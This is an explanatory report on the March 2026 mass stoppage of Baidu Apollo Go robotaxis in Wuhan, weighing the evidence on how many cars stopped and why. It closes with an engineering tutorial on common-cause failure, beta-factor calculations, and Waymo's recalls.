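# The Wuhan Apollo Go robotaxi outage as a common-mode failure

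## The evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a city of some 14 million people in central China. Many stood in live traffic lanes with passengers inside. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese internet and AI company Baidu. Wuhan's traffic police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed what had failed, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily.

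Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail because of one shared cause, and a common-mode failure when the units also fail in the same way, as the Wuhan cars did by stopping. When a hundred taxis stop on the same evening, they block roads across a city instead of the one lane a single breakdown would block, and their passengers all turn to the same police force and customer-service line.

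### Apollo Go and its largest city

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Baidu launched its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in August 2021. By February 2026 it had reached 26 cities worldwide and taken more than 20 million orders, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), and in the last quarter of 2025 alone it delivered 3.4 million fully driverless rides. In 2024 some of the cars still carried a person in the driver's seat who touched the wheel only when necessary. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told investors in spring 2024 that more than 55 per cent of rides had no such person, Fortune (2024) reported. Since February 2025 Apollo Go has run in mainland China with no safety staff in the cars, according to 新浪网's *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal Sina.

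Cars of this kind are Level 4 vehicles, which means they can drive without needing a human to take over, within stated limits of place and conditions. Within those limits, the car must handle any problem, including its own faults, because nobody on board is responsible for steering it to the kerb.

Passengers book rides on their phones. One passenger, whom the newspaper 钱江晚报 (2024) interviewed in July 2024, waited a few minutes for the car and unlocked it by typing the last four digits of a phone number on a screen in the rear window. The passenger then pressed a button on the screen behind the front seat to start the ride. The car drove 9.2 kilometres, mostly at about 50 km/h where the limit was 60, and gave way to cars that cut in. At difficult turns it waited so long for distant oncoming traffic that drivers behind honked. The trip cost 17.23 yuan after a discount of 37.54 yuan.

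Each ride also depends on equipment and people far from the car. The backend is the operator's central computers, which dispatch, monitor and support the cars over a mobile network. According to 新浪网, such systems also provide live updates to high-precision maps, manage traffic across the fleet and supply extra computing for complicated scenes. Remote assistance is advice or confirmation from a person at the operator's centre when a car's software cannot decide what to do. For example, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for confirmation to company staff, The Next Web reported.

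Baidu's Apollo Go began driverless commercial service in Wuhan in August 2022, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, and the city became its largest zone of fully driverless operation in China. By the end of 2023 the authorities had opened more than 3,378 kilometres of road to self-driving cars, counted in one direction, across 12 districts with over 7.7 million people, as 黄, 刘 and 张 (2024) reported in *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* for the provincial newspaper Hubei Daily. The cars already used the airport expressway. On 27 February 2024 they also began to cross the Yangtze, over the Yangsigang and Baishazhou bridges, which a Baidu manager said doubled both the service area and the population within it. During the outage two years later, 新浪网 reported stopped cars on the Baishazhou bridge, among other places.

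A ten-kilometre Apollo Go ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a commentary on the weeks after the outage. Baidu's sixth-generation car, the RT6, cost 204,600 yuan, 60 per cent less than the model before it. In August 2025 Li disclosed that Apollo Go had reached break-even per vehicle in Wuhan. As 虎嗅 points out, this meant only that the income from one car covered the direct cost of running it, not that the robotaxi business as a whole was profitable. Even so, Wuhan was Baidu's best evidence that driverless taxis could cover their costs in a large city, and the company was using the experience to expand abroad. On 30 March 2026, the day before the outage, it announced the start of driverless commercial service in Dubai.

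### From the first calls to the police notice

At 20:57, police began to receive calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the road, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode, a technology news site, says the cars began to halt at 20:57, while 新浪网 puts the stoppage at 20:00. Caixin's version is the most plausible. Someone had to come across a stopped car before calling the police, so the first cars probably halted some minutes before 20:57. If they had halted at 20:00, they would have stood on some of the city's busiest roads for almost an hour before anyone called.

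The cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, names the Second and Third Ring Roads, and 新浪网 adds the Taizihu bridge. Some cars were in fast lanes and others in the middle of an elevated carriageway, with their hazard lights flashing.

Some passengers describe a sudden stop, while others say their cars faltered first. A 26-year-old livestreamer who gave the name Luka told Bloomberg that the car halted suddenly on an expressway about 15 minutes into the ride (Insurance Journal, *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, and that Lu needed nearly two hours for a journey that usually takes 20 minutes. One passenger quoted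 by FintecDaily noticed jerks from the start of the ride, before the car turned a corner and stood still. Another, travelling with two friends, told Wired that the car stopped four or five times before coming to rest in front of an intersection (TechRadar, *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*, 2026). These accounts suggest that at least some of the cars did not follow the pattern reported by 新浪网, which writes that nearly 100 cars slowed at almost the same moment and then stood still.

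Passengers saw a message on the in-car screens telling them to stay in the car with their seat belts on. It said that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive within about five minutes. Many passengers waited far longer, and some could not get through to customer service for half an hour. Information Age quotes the police as saying that they were receiving calls "one after another".

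Traffic police, transport officials and Apollo Go employees went from car to car, helping passengers out and towing the vehicles away, according to TechNode. The police found someone to drive Luka's robotaxi to a safe spot, where Luka could get out. Lu's car left the main carriageway after its onboard emergency call system responded, so at least that car could still move. Another passenger wrote on social media that after 22:30 the company had cancelled their order and left them on an overpass among dump trucks. 新浪网 says the disruption lasted nearly two hours, whereas TechNode says the last stranded passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April. The two can both be right if traffic began to move again on most roads while crews were still reaching the last cars.

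Early on 1 April the traffic police said on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. They said that passengers had left the cars without injury, that a first assessment pointed to a system failure, and that the investigation was continuing. Baidu did not respond to requests for comment from several news organisations. The outage was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China, according to AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Apollo Go had already had smaller failures in Wuhan. In July 2024 several of its cars stopped in the street and caused traffic jams, and that August the company suspended service because of a fault in its maps.

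Apollo Go's customer-service staff then gave two incompatible accounts of whether the cars were running again. They told Wang's news outlet, Jiemian, that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but declined to give details. On 1 April they also confirmed that the company had suspended all commercial orders across the city, according to FintecDaily and 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). TechNode reported a citywide suspension and a gradual return in the same sentence. The company may have put some cars back on the road and then withdrawn them, but none of these outlets gives the hour of either statement, so the order of events is uncertain. The suspension is consistent with what followed, as Wuhan residents could not hail the cars again until August, and then only in some districts.

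### Collisions, and passengers who stayed inside

Other drivers hit some of the stationary cars. TechNode and 凤凰网 both report several rear-end collisions, which 凤凰网 attributes to drivers who could not swerve in time. Most of the direct evidence is video. Wang mentions clips of Apollo Go cars being hit from behind, and TechRadar describes dashcam footage that appears to show a driver hitting a stopped robotaxi on a busy multi-lane highway. Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网 gives a number. The evidence reasonably supports "several collisions", but a firm count would require police or insurance records.

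The police reported no injuries, and the accounts from July and September 2026 do not contradict this. The lack of injuries was probably partly luck, because a car stopped in the fast lane of an expressway at night endangers both its passengers and the people in the vehicle behind.

A traffic officer said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic and called the police instead, as Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported. Several headlines nevertheless described passengers as "trapped". The passenger whose car had stopped after turning a corner pressed the door button after a short talk with customer service and walked away. Leaving was much harder on the ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. AP describes passengers in the middle lane with vehicles passing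 on both sides. Lu's doors opened too, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. So did Luka, whom customer service had also asked to remain in the car.

A passenger whose car had stopped in the middle of an elevated road told 王 they had been close to tears and too scared to get out. That passenger received a half-price coupon. Lu got a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers, but thought this was too little for the lost time and distress. Everyone got out safely, as the police said, but some people had spent an hour or two in their cars, afraid to leave even though they could have opened the doors at any time.

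### How many cars stopped

The figure of "at least 100" comes from a single source, the traffic officer just mentioned, who gave it in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. AP attributes "more than 100" to the written police statement, but this is probably a mistake. Bloomberg cited the same statement and reported that the number of cars was unclear, and FintecDaily's summary of the statement contains no figure.

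Later Chinese accounts give slightly lower figures. 新浪网 reports nearly 100 cars, and 凤凰网's July article reports about 80 to 100. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) gives around 100. Two reports fall well outside this range. TechNode, drawing on witnesses and passengers, reports dozens, as one would expect from people who each saw only part of the city. Information Age reports hundreds but gives no source. About 100 is the best available estimate, but it comes from people who were clearing roads and may leave out cars that stopped somewhere harmless and prompted no call.

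The size of the fleet is less certain, because Baidu does not publish it. TechRadar reports more than 500 driverless cars in Wuhan, but that figure dates back to at least August 2024, when it appeared in OECD's *Fatal braking failure sparks safety concerns for China’s Wuhan robotaxi fleet* (2024), a summary in its database of AI incidents. 黄 and colleagues had counted nearly 570 self-driving vehicles in the city that March, including driverless buses. The Next Web reports more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's story dates the same figure to late 2024. AP reports "hundreds" in Wuhan and more than 1,000 for the whole company, so someone may have mistaken the company's total for the city's.

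A rough calculation supports the higher figure. The Next Web reports more than 300,000 rides a week at Apollo Go's busiest times in late 2025, or about 43,000 a day. FintecDaily puts the peak rate in Wuhan at 20 orders per car per day. Even if every car in every city had worked at that rate, Apollo Go would have needed over 2,100 cars. A total of "more than 1,000" is therefore probably well below the real number, and a Wuhan fleet above 1,000 is quite possible.

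At these fleet sizes, 80 to 100 stopped cars would be 8 to 20 per cent of the fleet. Some of the fleet will have been charging, under repair or parked, so the share of cars on the road that stopped matters more. That share is unknown because the number of cars on the road at nine o'clock that evening is not public. If 100 cars stopped, they could have been an eighth of 800 cars on the road or half of 200. The share would be one of the better clues to the cause, since a fault that halts every car in service points to a different shared component from one that halts only the cars in some parts of the city.

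## What is known about the cause

On the evening of the outage, a fault interrupted the cars' trips, and the cars stopped in traffic lanes instead of moving out of the way. Robotaxis generally pull over to a safe place when something goes wrong, as Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) pointed out, and it was unclear why these cars had not. Videos and passengers' accounts document the stopping fairly well. The fault is harder to establish because neither Baidu nor the authorities have published an account of it. The evidence about the fault consists of a few short official statements, the explanations passengers got in their cars, and the opinions of outside experts.

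### The police notice and the promised report

The only official finding on the cause is still the traffic police's notice of 1 April, which gave a preliminary verdict of "system failure". Caixin also hedged, writing of a "suspected system failure", but Reuters opened its story by reporting that a system failure had caused the outage and mentioned the open investigation further down. The police had good reason to be cautious, because they issued the notice within hours, when crews had only just reached the last passengers, and can hardly have examined the company's records by then.

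The police used the word "system", which could mean the software that drives each car, the backend, or the connection between the two. They therefore told the public little more than that the cars had not broken down independently, which was already obvious from the number of cars that stopped.

On 2 April an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the root cause and pressing the company to make corrections. The employee said the bureau would publish the findings in an official notice, according to FintecDaily. It appears not to have done so by the start of December 2026. 王 wrote in late June that, as far as the public could see, the affair had ended with the police attributing the outage to a "system failure". In mid-July a Korean trade newspaper still reported nothing beyond the provisional police finding (ETNews, *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, 2026).

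The most recent account, which 虎嗅 published on 27 November, refers only to an abnormal stoppage of many cars. By then local authorities had told residents that Apollo Go was testing cars on roads in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial trial service. The authorities may well have reached a conclusion about the cause before they allowed the tests, but if so, they have not shared it.

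### What Baidu told passengers and investors

Baidu has never publicly explained the outage, but passengers got two short explanations that night from its cars and customer-service staff. FintecDaily, citing the Chinese outlet Red Star News, quotes a passenger whose car screen said the driving system was "abnormal". An agent the passenger reached with the SOS button blamed a network fault. Wang reported that an automated voice message in Lu Guanggu's car gave a "network issue" as the reason about half an hour after the car stopped. Customer-service staff also told local media that network abnormalities caused the trouble, according to the news site EVMagz.

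The company has not specified which network. *China’s self-driving taxi Carrot Run shuts down Wuhan* (King of Computer Media, 2026) noted that the word could refer to the car's connection with the cloud or to signals inside the car between its sensors and its decision-making software.

The two explanations are compatible, since a car's software might well classify a lost connection as an abnormality of the driving system. But both could be stock phrases. The screen's promise of help within about five minutes suggests that Baidu had written the text for single breakdowns, and an agent taking one call after another would have repeated whatever supervisors had passed on. Still, the agent, the automated voice and the statements to the press all pointed to a network. This deserves some weight because it is the closest thing to inside information that has come out, although the word "network" is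 also convenient for a company because it can suggest that somebody else's equipment failed.

Seven weeks later, in a call with investors on 18 May, Robin Li said that as Apollo Go grew, it had met "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", which the company had handled rigorously and used to strengthen its operations (Baidu's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). Li did not mention the outage, and described Apollo Go's safety record as industry-leading. The finance chief mentioned Wuhan only as the city where the service had broken even. One analyst asked about robotaxis, but only about overseas business, profit margins and Baidu's long-term role in the industry.

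Li was probably alluding to Wuhan. The remark fits a backend that could not handle the number of cars, because a small fleet would never have reached that limit. But it also fits almost any other shared fault, since a bad software update, for example, would stop more cars in a larger fleet. Later in the call, Li used a similar phrase about unusual situations that appear only at a certain scale, arguing that experience in China would help Baidu abroad. The theme seems to have been prepared, and investors could not tell from it which component failed.

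Baidu has since added a risk notice to the terms that passengers accept when they order a car. FintecDaily reports that the version of 18 August lists network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures among the known risks, and treats each order as voluntary acceptance of them. The list protects Baidu in a dispute, but it is too broad to identify a single cause. By September Baidu had not described its corrections either, and 虎嗅 observed that the robotaxi news in its third-quarter results in November did not mention Wuhan.

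### How a lost connection became the accepted cause

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, gave the most specific expert opinion. Zhu told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and the backend was a more likely cause than a failure of the self-driving software, because many cars had stopped at the same time. This is a good argument against independent software crashes, which would not stop a hundred cars in one evening. It is weaker against a shared software fault, since cars running the same program can fail together while still connected to the backend. Zhu's conclusion therefore needs support from other evidence.

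An unnamed industry source gave The Paper a different account, saying that an unexpected situation had probably triggered the cars' safety self-check and that they had stopped as a deliberate precaution. The source compared this with the San Francisco power cut that brought Waymo's cars to a stop. The cause was plain to see in San Francisco, but nobody has reported a comparable event on Wuhan's roads that evening. The self-check may explain how the cars came to stop, but not what it detected. It could have detected a lost connection, so Zhu and the source may both be right.

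Other unnamed experts, cited by TechNode, suggested either a fault in cloud communication or a weakness in the system's algorithms. King of Computer Media argued that a self-check in so many cars at once usually points to a general failure of perception or judgement. None of them claimed to have seen data from the cars.

By the summer, some Chinese outlets were presenting one of these possibilities as established. 凤凰网's July article states, without naming a source, that the root cause was an interruption of communication between the cars and the cloud platform. 凤凰网's August report attributes the outage to a fault in the cloud system and gives only "according to reports" as its source. The two claims differ, because a server can fail while the connection to it still works. FintecDaily writes that Baidu has not disclosed what triggered the "large-scale cloud failure", which assumes that the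 cloud failed. Its closing commentary is more careful and refers to a "cloud or communication" failure.

These outlets may have had sources they did not mention. More probably, writers drew on earlier articles and began to report Zhu's opinion and the customer-service explanation as fact. 王 and 凤凰网 also connect the outage with a new national safety standard, which will require a car to stop safely by itself when it loses its remote connection. The standard is poor evidence of a lost connection in Wuhan, because the industry ministry published a draft for comment in February, before the outage.

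### Five explanations and the evidence from the road

Five kinds of fault could have stopped the cars: a loss of the mobile network, the failure of a backend service, a faulty release of software, maps or configuration, a self-check that reacted to bad data, and a mistaken stop command. Each would have left different traces, and accounts from that evening make some more likely than others. 王 reports that paid online accounts spread false information about Baidu after the outage and that the company went to the police, so reporters' interviews with passengers are more reliable evidence than anonymous posts.

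Whatever failed probably served much or all of Wuhan and no other city. King of Computer Media lists stopped cars on the Second Ring Road at Optics Valley, on a ramp of the same road in Hankou and on the South Third Ring Road, among other sites. These sites are many kilometres apart, on both sides of the Yangtze. Every report puts the stopped cars in Wuhan, although Apollo Go also operated in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Apollo Go later suspended service in several other places, according to 王, but the company or the regulators could have done so as a precaution.

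The stopped cars also seem to have been only part of the Wuhan fleet, even if the higher count of about 180 is correct. King of Computer Media attributes that count to a later police statement, but none of the better-sourced accounts repeats it. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the number of cars on the road that evening is unknown.

A general failure of the mobile network is unlikely to have caused the outage. It would have cut off everyone who used the same carrier in the affected areas, and in a city as large as Wuhan that would have made news by itself. Passengers in the stopped cars could still call the police, and they kept dialling customer service. One got through after more than 20 attempts, according to 凤凰网. The difficulty seems to have been busy lines, since the phones had a signal. At least one car could make calls too, because the Red Star News passenger's SOS call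 was answered quickly.

A narrower failure is still possible. Companies that connect many vehicles can route the vehicles' data through a private gateway, separate from ordinary phone traffic. If Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan shared such a gateway, its failure would have cut them all off from the backend without affecting other network users. SOS calls could still have connected if they took a different route.

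**The failure of a backend service** would account for more of the details. It would affect one operator's cars, and it could disable some functions while others kept working, which is roughly what passengers described. The app still showed Lu's trip as active, as it would if the order-tracking server was running but had stopped receiving updates from the car. The Red Star News passenger began a ride in a car that jerked from the start, so Apollo Go's ordering system was probably still assigning cars when the trouble began. Some SOS calls connected, while 凤凰网 reports that the system repeatedly disconnected another passenger. Slow or intermittent server responses might also explain why one car stopped four or five times before it came to rest.

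The partial stoppage is harder to explain this way. Different groups of cars may have depended on different servers, or perhaps the only cars that stopped were those that needed a response while the service was down. The second possibility would apply especially to remote help. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, an Apollo Go car that needs assistance relies on a remote driver at Baidu's support centre in Wuhan. If the cars had lost contact only with that centre, they would have stopped one by one, as each met something it could not handle. That would fit a staggered stoppage of part of the fleet, but it fits less well with cars that halted on open expressways, where they should seldom need help.

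The passengers' evidence is consistent with either a failed backend service or a failed gateway. In both cases, the car sends a message and receives no reply, and its software could report a "network issue".

**A faulty release** of new software, maps or settings would explain why only some cars stopped, because operators can send a release to some cars before others. A fault in the map of Wuhan would also leave other cities unaffected, and Apollo Go had suspended its Wuhan service over a map fault in August 2024. But if the release had damaged the software or maps in the cars, it would have had to take effect while they were carrying passengers. The Red Star News passenger noticed that the car was following the correct route even as it jerked. Lu's car could still leave the main carriageway, so its driving software worked. A fault of this kind would also give staff no obvious reason to mention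 a network.

A bad release to the backend is more plausible. Engineers can bring a server down by changing its configuration, and passengers would see the same thing as in any other backend failure. A faulty release and a backend failure could therefore be part of the same event, with the first causing the second.

**A self-check set off by bad data.** The connection may have worked but sent the cars the same wrong information, such as a corrupted live map update. Each car's self-check would then have failed and stopped the car. This would account for the "abnormal" message on the screen and the SOS calls that connected. It could also account for the repeated stops, if the check failed, passed and failed again. If the data covered only Wuhan, the trouble would have stayed there. The main evidence against this explanation is again the company's reference to a network. Staff may have used the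 word loosely, so bad data remains a serious possibility.

If Baidu can stop its cars remotely, a person or program could have caused the outage by sending a stop command by mistake. The cars would then probably have stopped cleanly and almost together, as 新浪网 described, but several passengers described something less orderly. Baidu could also presumably have cancelled the command within minutes, because its connection to the cars would have been working, yet some passengers waited nearly two hours. There is little evidence for a mistaken command, and none of the named experts or outlets has suggested one.

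Nobody has reported signs of a cyberattack either, but the cars' behaviour does not rule one out, because an attacker could in principle cause any of these five faults.

The best explanation is that the cars lost contact with the backend because a backend service or a link used only by Apollo Go failed. A bad backend release may have triggered the failure. Zhu's view is therefore fairly well supported, though more by the network messages and the mix of working and broken functions than by the fact that many cars stopped together. The strongest alternative is bad data shared by the cars. A fault in the cars' own software or maps is less likely, and a general network failure or a mistaken command is less likely still. This ranking depends heavily on two passengers' accounts and the word "network", and a few lines from the cars' logs could overturn it.

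### Records that would settle the question

Baidu should have most of the records that could show which of these explanations is right, and the mobile carrier should have the rest.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Time of the last backend message each car received, and the reason its software logged for stopping | Whether the cars lost contact before they stopped or stopped while still connected |
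| The carrier's connection records for the cars | Whether the mobile link dropped or Baidu's servers stopped answering over a working link |
| Error and load records from the backend | Which service failed, if any, and whether too many requests had overloaded it |
| Changes to software, maps and configuration before the outage, with the version in each car | Whether the stopped cars shared a release that the others lacked, or a change had disabled a server |
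| Live data sent to the cars in the minutes before they stopped | Whether their self-checks reacted to the same wrong information |
| Commands sent to the cars | Whether anyone, or any program, ordered them to stop |

A simpler record, listing every Apollo Go car on the road in Wuhan at nine o'clock that evening, would also help. It would give each car's position, software version and server, and whether the car stopped. Investigators could then calculate what share of the cars stopped, a figure now missing, and look for what those cars had in common. Baidu could publish the list without revealing much about how its technology works.

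## What common-mode failure means and how to calculate it

Engineers can classify an outage before they know which part failed, because the main categories depend on how the failures relate to one another. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear safety. Reactor designers install several copies of important pumps, valves and sensors, so they need to know how likely all the copies are to fail together.

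### Four kinds of failure

Two failures are independent if one does not change the chance of the other. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988). If two cars fail independently and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a given hour, the chance that both stop in that hour is 1 in a million.

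In a common-cause failure, several units are out of action at the same time, or nearly so, as a direct result of a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from a Norwegian university, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic defect or event, such as a programming error. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several units to it, such as identical software, a common location or the same maintenance staff. Both are necessary, because a programming error in software that only one car uses will stop only that car, and identical software does no harm if it contains no serious error. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that mistakes in design and maintenance were the main causes of such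 failures.

The same cause can make units fail in different ways. If a faulty map made some robotaxis stop and sent others down the wrong street, the failures would have a common cause but not a common mode. Older authors often used "common-mode" for all common-cause failures, as Watson and Edwards did in their title. Rausand and Lundteigen note that engineers still have no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure after almost five decades of work.

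In a cascading failure, one unit's breakdown causes the next. For example, a robotaxi might stop in a junction and trap another behind it until that one fails too. A crew can halt a cascade by moving the first car quickly, but in a common-cause failure the other cars may already have stopped by the time the crew arrives.

### Why redundancy fails against a shared cause

Suppose a plant has two identical pressure sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. Each sensor fails unnoticed at a rate λ, and inspectors test both at intervals of length τ. Both sensors work right after a test. The chance that a particular one has failed then climbs to about λτ by the next test, so it averages about λτ/2. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both have failed climbs to about (λτ)² and averages about (λτ)²/3, which is much smaller.

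The beta-factor model adds shared causes to this calculation. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from causes it shares with other units. The failure rate λ has an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. Rausand and Lundteigen credit the engineer K. N. Fleming with introducing the model in 1975. The idea may be slightly older, since Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) had already addressed the problem. By 1976 analysts had applied the method to all the redundant active components in a study of a gas-cooled reactor.

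For the two sensors, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that neither responds as approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

Suppose each sensor has a 2 per cent chance of failing between tests, so that λτ is 0.02. With no shared causes, the chance that both sensors are out of action at once is about 1 in 7,500. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, it rises to about 1 in 1,600, and the shared term accounts for four-fifths of that. A third sensor would reduce the risk to 1 in 500,000 if all failures were independent, but only to about 1 in 2,000 with the shared failures included. More sensors would barely reduce the risk further, because the shared term stays the same however many there are.

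Engineers usually estimate β from checklists or operating records. The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training, and gives values between 0.5 and 10 per cent. An older checklist by Humphreys can give values from about 0.1 to 30 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC 61508 scores seem arbitrary.

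Operating records also have problems. Analysts classified 2,654 events at American reactors from 1972 to 1981 and found that 113, or about 4 per cent, were common-cause events. This percentage is not a beta factor, because β is calculated from failures of units, and each common-cause event involves at least two units. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also warns against applying such totals to a particular plant without checking whether each event is relevant to it.

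Software can make the problem worse. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson point out that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread over time. Two pumps with the same badly made bearing will probably wear out in different weeks, which gives staff a chance to find the defect after the first breakdown. Identical programs in identical systems, however, can fail at the same moment. Robotaxis that share software and a backend are exposed to this kind of failure.

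### A worked example with 1,000 cars

A city that allows robotaxis on its roads relies on them to break down one at a time, so that traffic can get round a stopped car and a crew can reach it. A shared fault removes that protection by stopping many cars at once. This is similar to two redundant sensors failing together, although robotaxis are not spares for one another.

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe Baidu's fleet. If 1,000 cars run around the clock and each stops unexpectedly once per 1,000 hours on average, the operator should expect one stop an hour.

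If the stops are independent, the number in any hour follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unconnected events. With an average of one stop per hour, the probability of exactly *k* stops is e⁻¹/*k*!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Five or more stops in an hour would happen about every 11 days, and ten or more about once in a thousand years. The probability of 100 or more is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, so it almost certainly would not happen even once in 10¹⁴ hours, roughly the age of the universe.

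Now let β be 1 per cent, and let each shared fault halt a tenth of the fleet, or 100 cars. The frequency of such faults follows in three steps:

1. Each car stops 0.001 times an hour, and 1 per cent of these stops come from shared faults, which makes 0.00001 an hour.
2. Any given car has a one-in-ten chance of being among those that a shared fault halts. Shared faults must therefore occur ten times as often as one car experiences them, or 0.0001 times an hour.
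3. That is one shared fault every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

The average is still one stop an hour, because independent faults now cause 0.99 stops an hour and shared faults add 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01. An operator that reported only this average would publish the same figure whether its fleet was practically immune to a 100-car stoppage or likely to have one within a couple of years. Even the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much the hourly count varies, would rise only from 1 to 1.4.

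In general, the rate of shared faults is βλ/*f*, where *f* is the share of the fleet that each one halts. This rate does not depend on fleet size. If β, λ and *f* stay the same, a fleet of 5,000 cars will have mass stoppages as often as a fleet of 1,000, but each one will strand 500 cars instead of 100. The table shows how the average wait between shared faults changes with β and *f*, for cars that each stop once per 1,000 hours.

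| Beta factor | Wait if each shared fault halts a tenth of the fleet | Wait if each shared fault halts the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 14 months | 11 years |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 14 months |

The waits in the right-hand column are longer only because β is fixed. If shared faults account for 1 per cent of all stops, those stops could come from fairly frequent stoppages of 100 cars or rarer ones of 1,000. To estimate how bad the worst evening will be, an analyst therefore needs both β and the fault's reach, meaning the number of cars it can stop.

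The original beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure disables all the units, but later models allow for partial failures. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes a lethal shock, which is certain to disable every component in a system, from a nonlethal shock, in which each component has some independent chance of failing. If the shared faults in the example were nonlethal shocks and each car had a one-in-ten chance of failing, most of the faults would halt between 80 and 120 cars.

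These results depend on the chosen figures, and β is the least certain of them. The checklists cover small groups of safety devices in industrial plants, so their ranges may not suit a fleet that shares a backend. The comparison with independent stops is much less sensitive to β. Even at a β of 0.01 per cent, far below either checklist's range, a 100-car stoppage would occur about once in 114 years.

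### Availability has a ceiling

Operators of large systems often measure reliability as availability, the share of time in which a system can do its job. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, gives a short formula for a fleet of repair robots in space:

fleet availability ≈ (1 − *q*) × independent availability

Here *q* is the probability of a common-mode failure, and independent availability is the probability that enough robots are working if they fail only independently. Spare robots can bring independent availability close to 1, but fleet availability cannot exceed 1 − *q*. In Turyshev's example, independent availability is 0.9995, or about four and a half hours out of service a year. A common-mode probability of 0.001 reduces fleet availability to 0.9985, or about 13 hours out of service a year. Adding more robots of the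 same design could raise it to no more than 0.999.

In the formula, a common-mode failure means the loss of the whole fleet. For partial and temporary losses, Turyshev multiplies an event's frequency by the share of capacity it removes and by its duration. In the example of 1,000 cars, suppose every stopped car is out of service for two hours. Independent stops then take each car out of service for about 17 hours a year. Shared faults do so for about 10 minutes a year on average, since they are rare and affect only a tenth of the fleet.

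Mass stoppages barely reduce availability. An operator that cares mainly about revenue might reasonably accept them, because it loses far more working time to ordinary breakdowns. But a hundred cars blocking roads on one evening do more harm than one car doing so on each of a hundred evenings, even if availability is the same. Similarly, Turyshev writes that the probability of losing a space mission depends on how losses are distributed as well as on their average. A regulator should therefore ask for both the average number of stops and the largest number of cars that stopped within an hour.

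### A shared defect that appears in one car at a time

In June 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Two more recalls followed in November, each apparently covering the entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

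Waymo's cars had a shared root cause (a weakness in the driving system) and a strong coupling factor (closely related software). Yet thousands of them did not fail together, because a car that mishandles closed lanes behaves normally until it meets one. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, about one every four or five days, with no collisions or injuries.

Whether these were common-cause failures depends on timing. The usual definitions require failures to happen at the same time or within a short interval. Rausand and Lundteigen cite a stricter list by Smith and Watson (1980), which requires a defined critical period, such as the length of a flight. Incidents days apart do not meet that test. Although the whole fleet shared the defect, most of the failures were separate events, and a crew could deal with each one before the next occurred.

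The exception was 9 November, when Waymo recorded three more incidents. If incidents had continued independently at the earlier rate, a day with three or more would have occurred about once in 700 days. Rivers also mentions three Waymo cars that drove into an active construction zone the day before another car tried to overtake a police roadblock. These were probably the same three incidents. If so, one construction site triggered the shared defect in three cars, which would make this a small common-mode failure.

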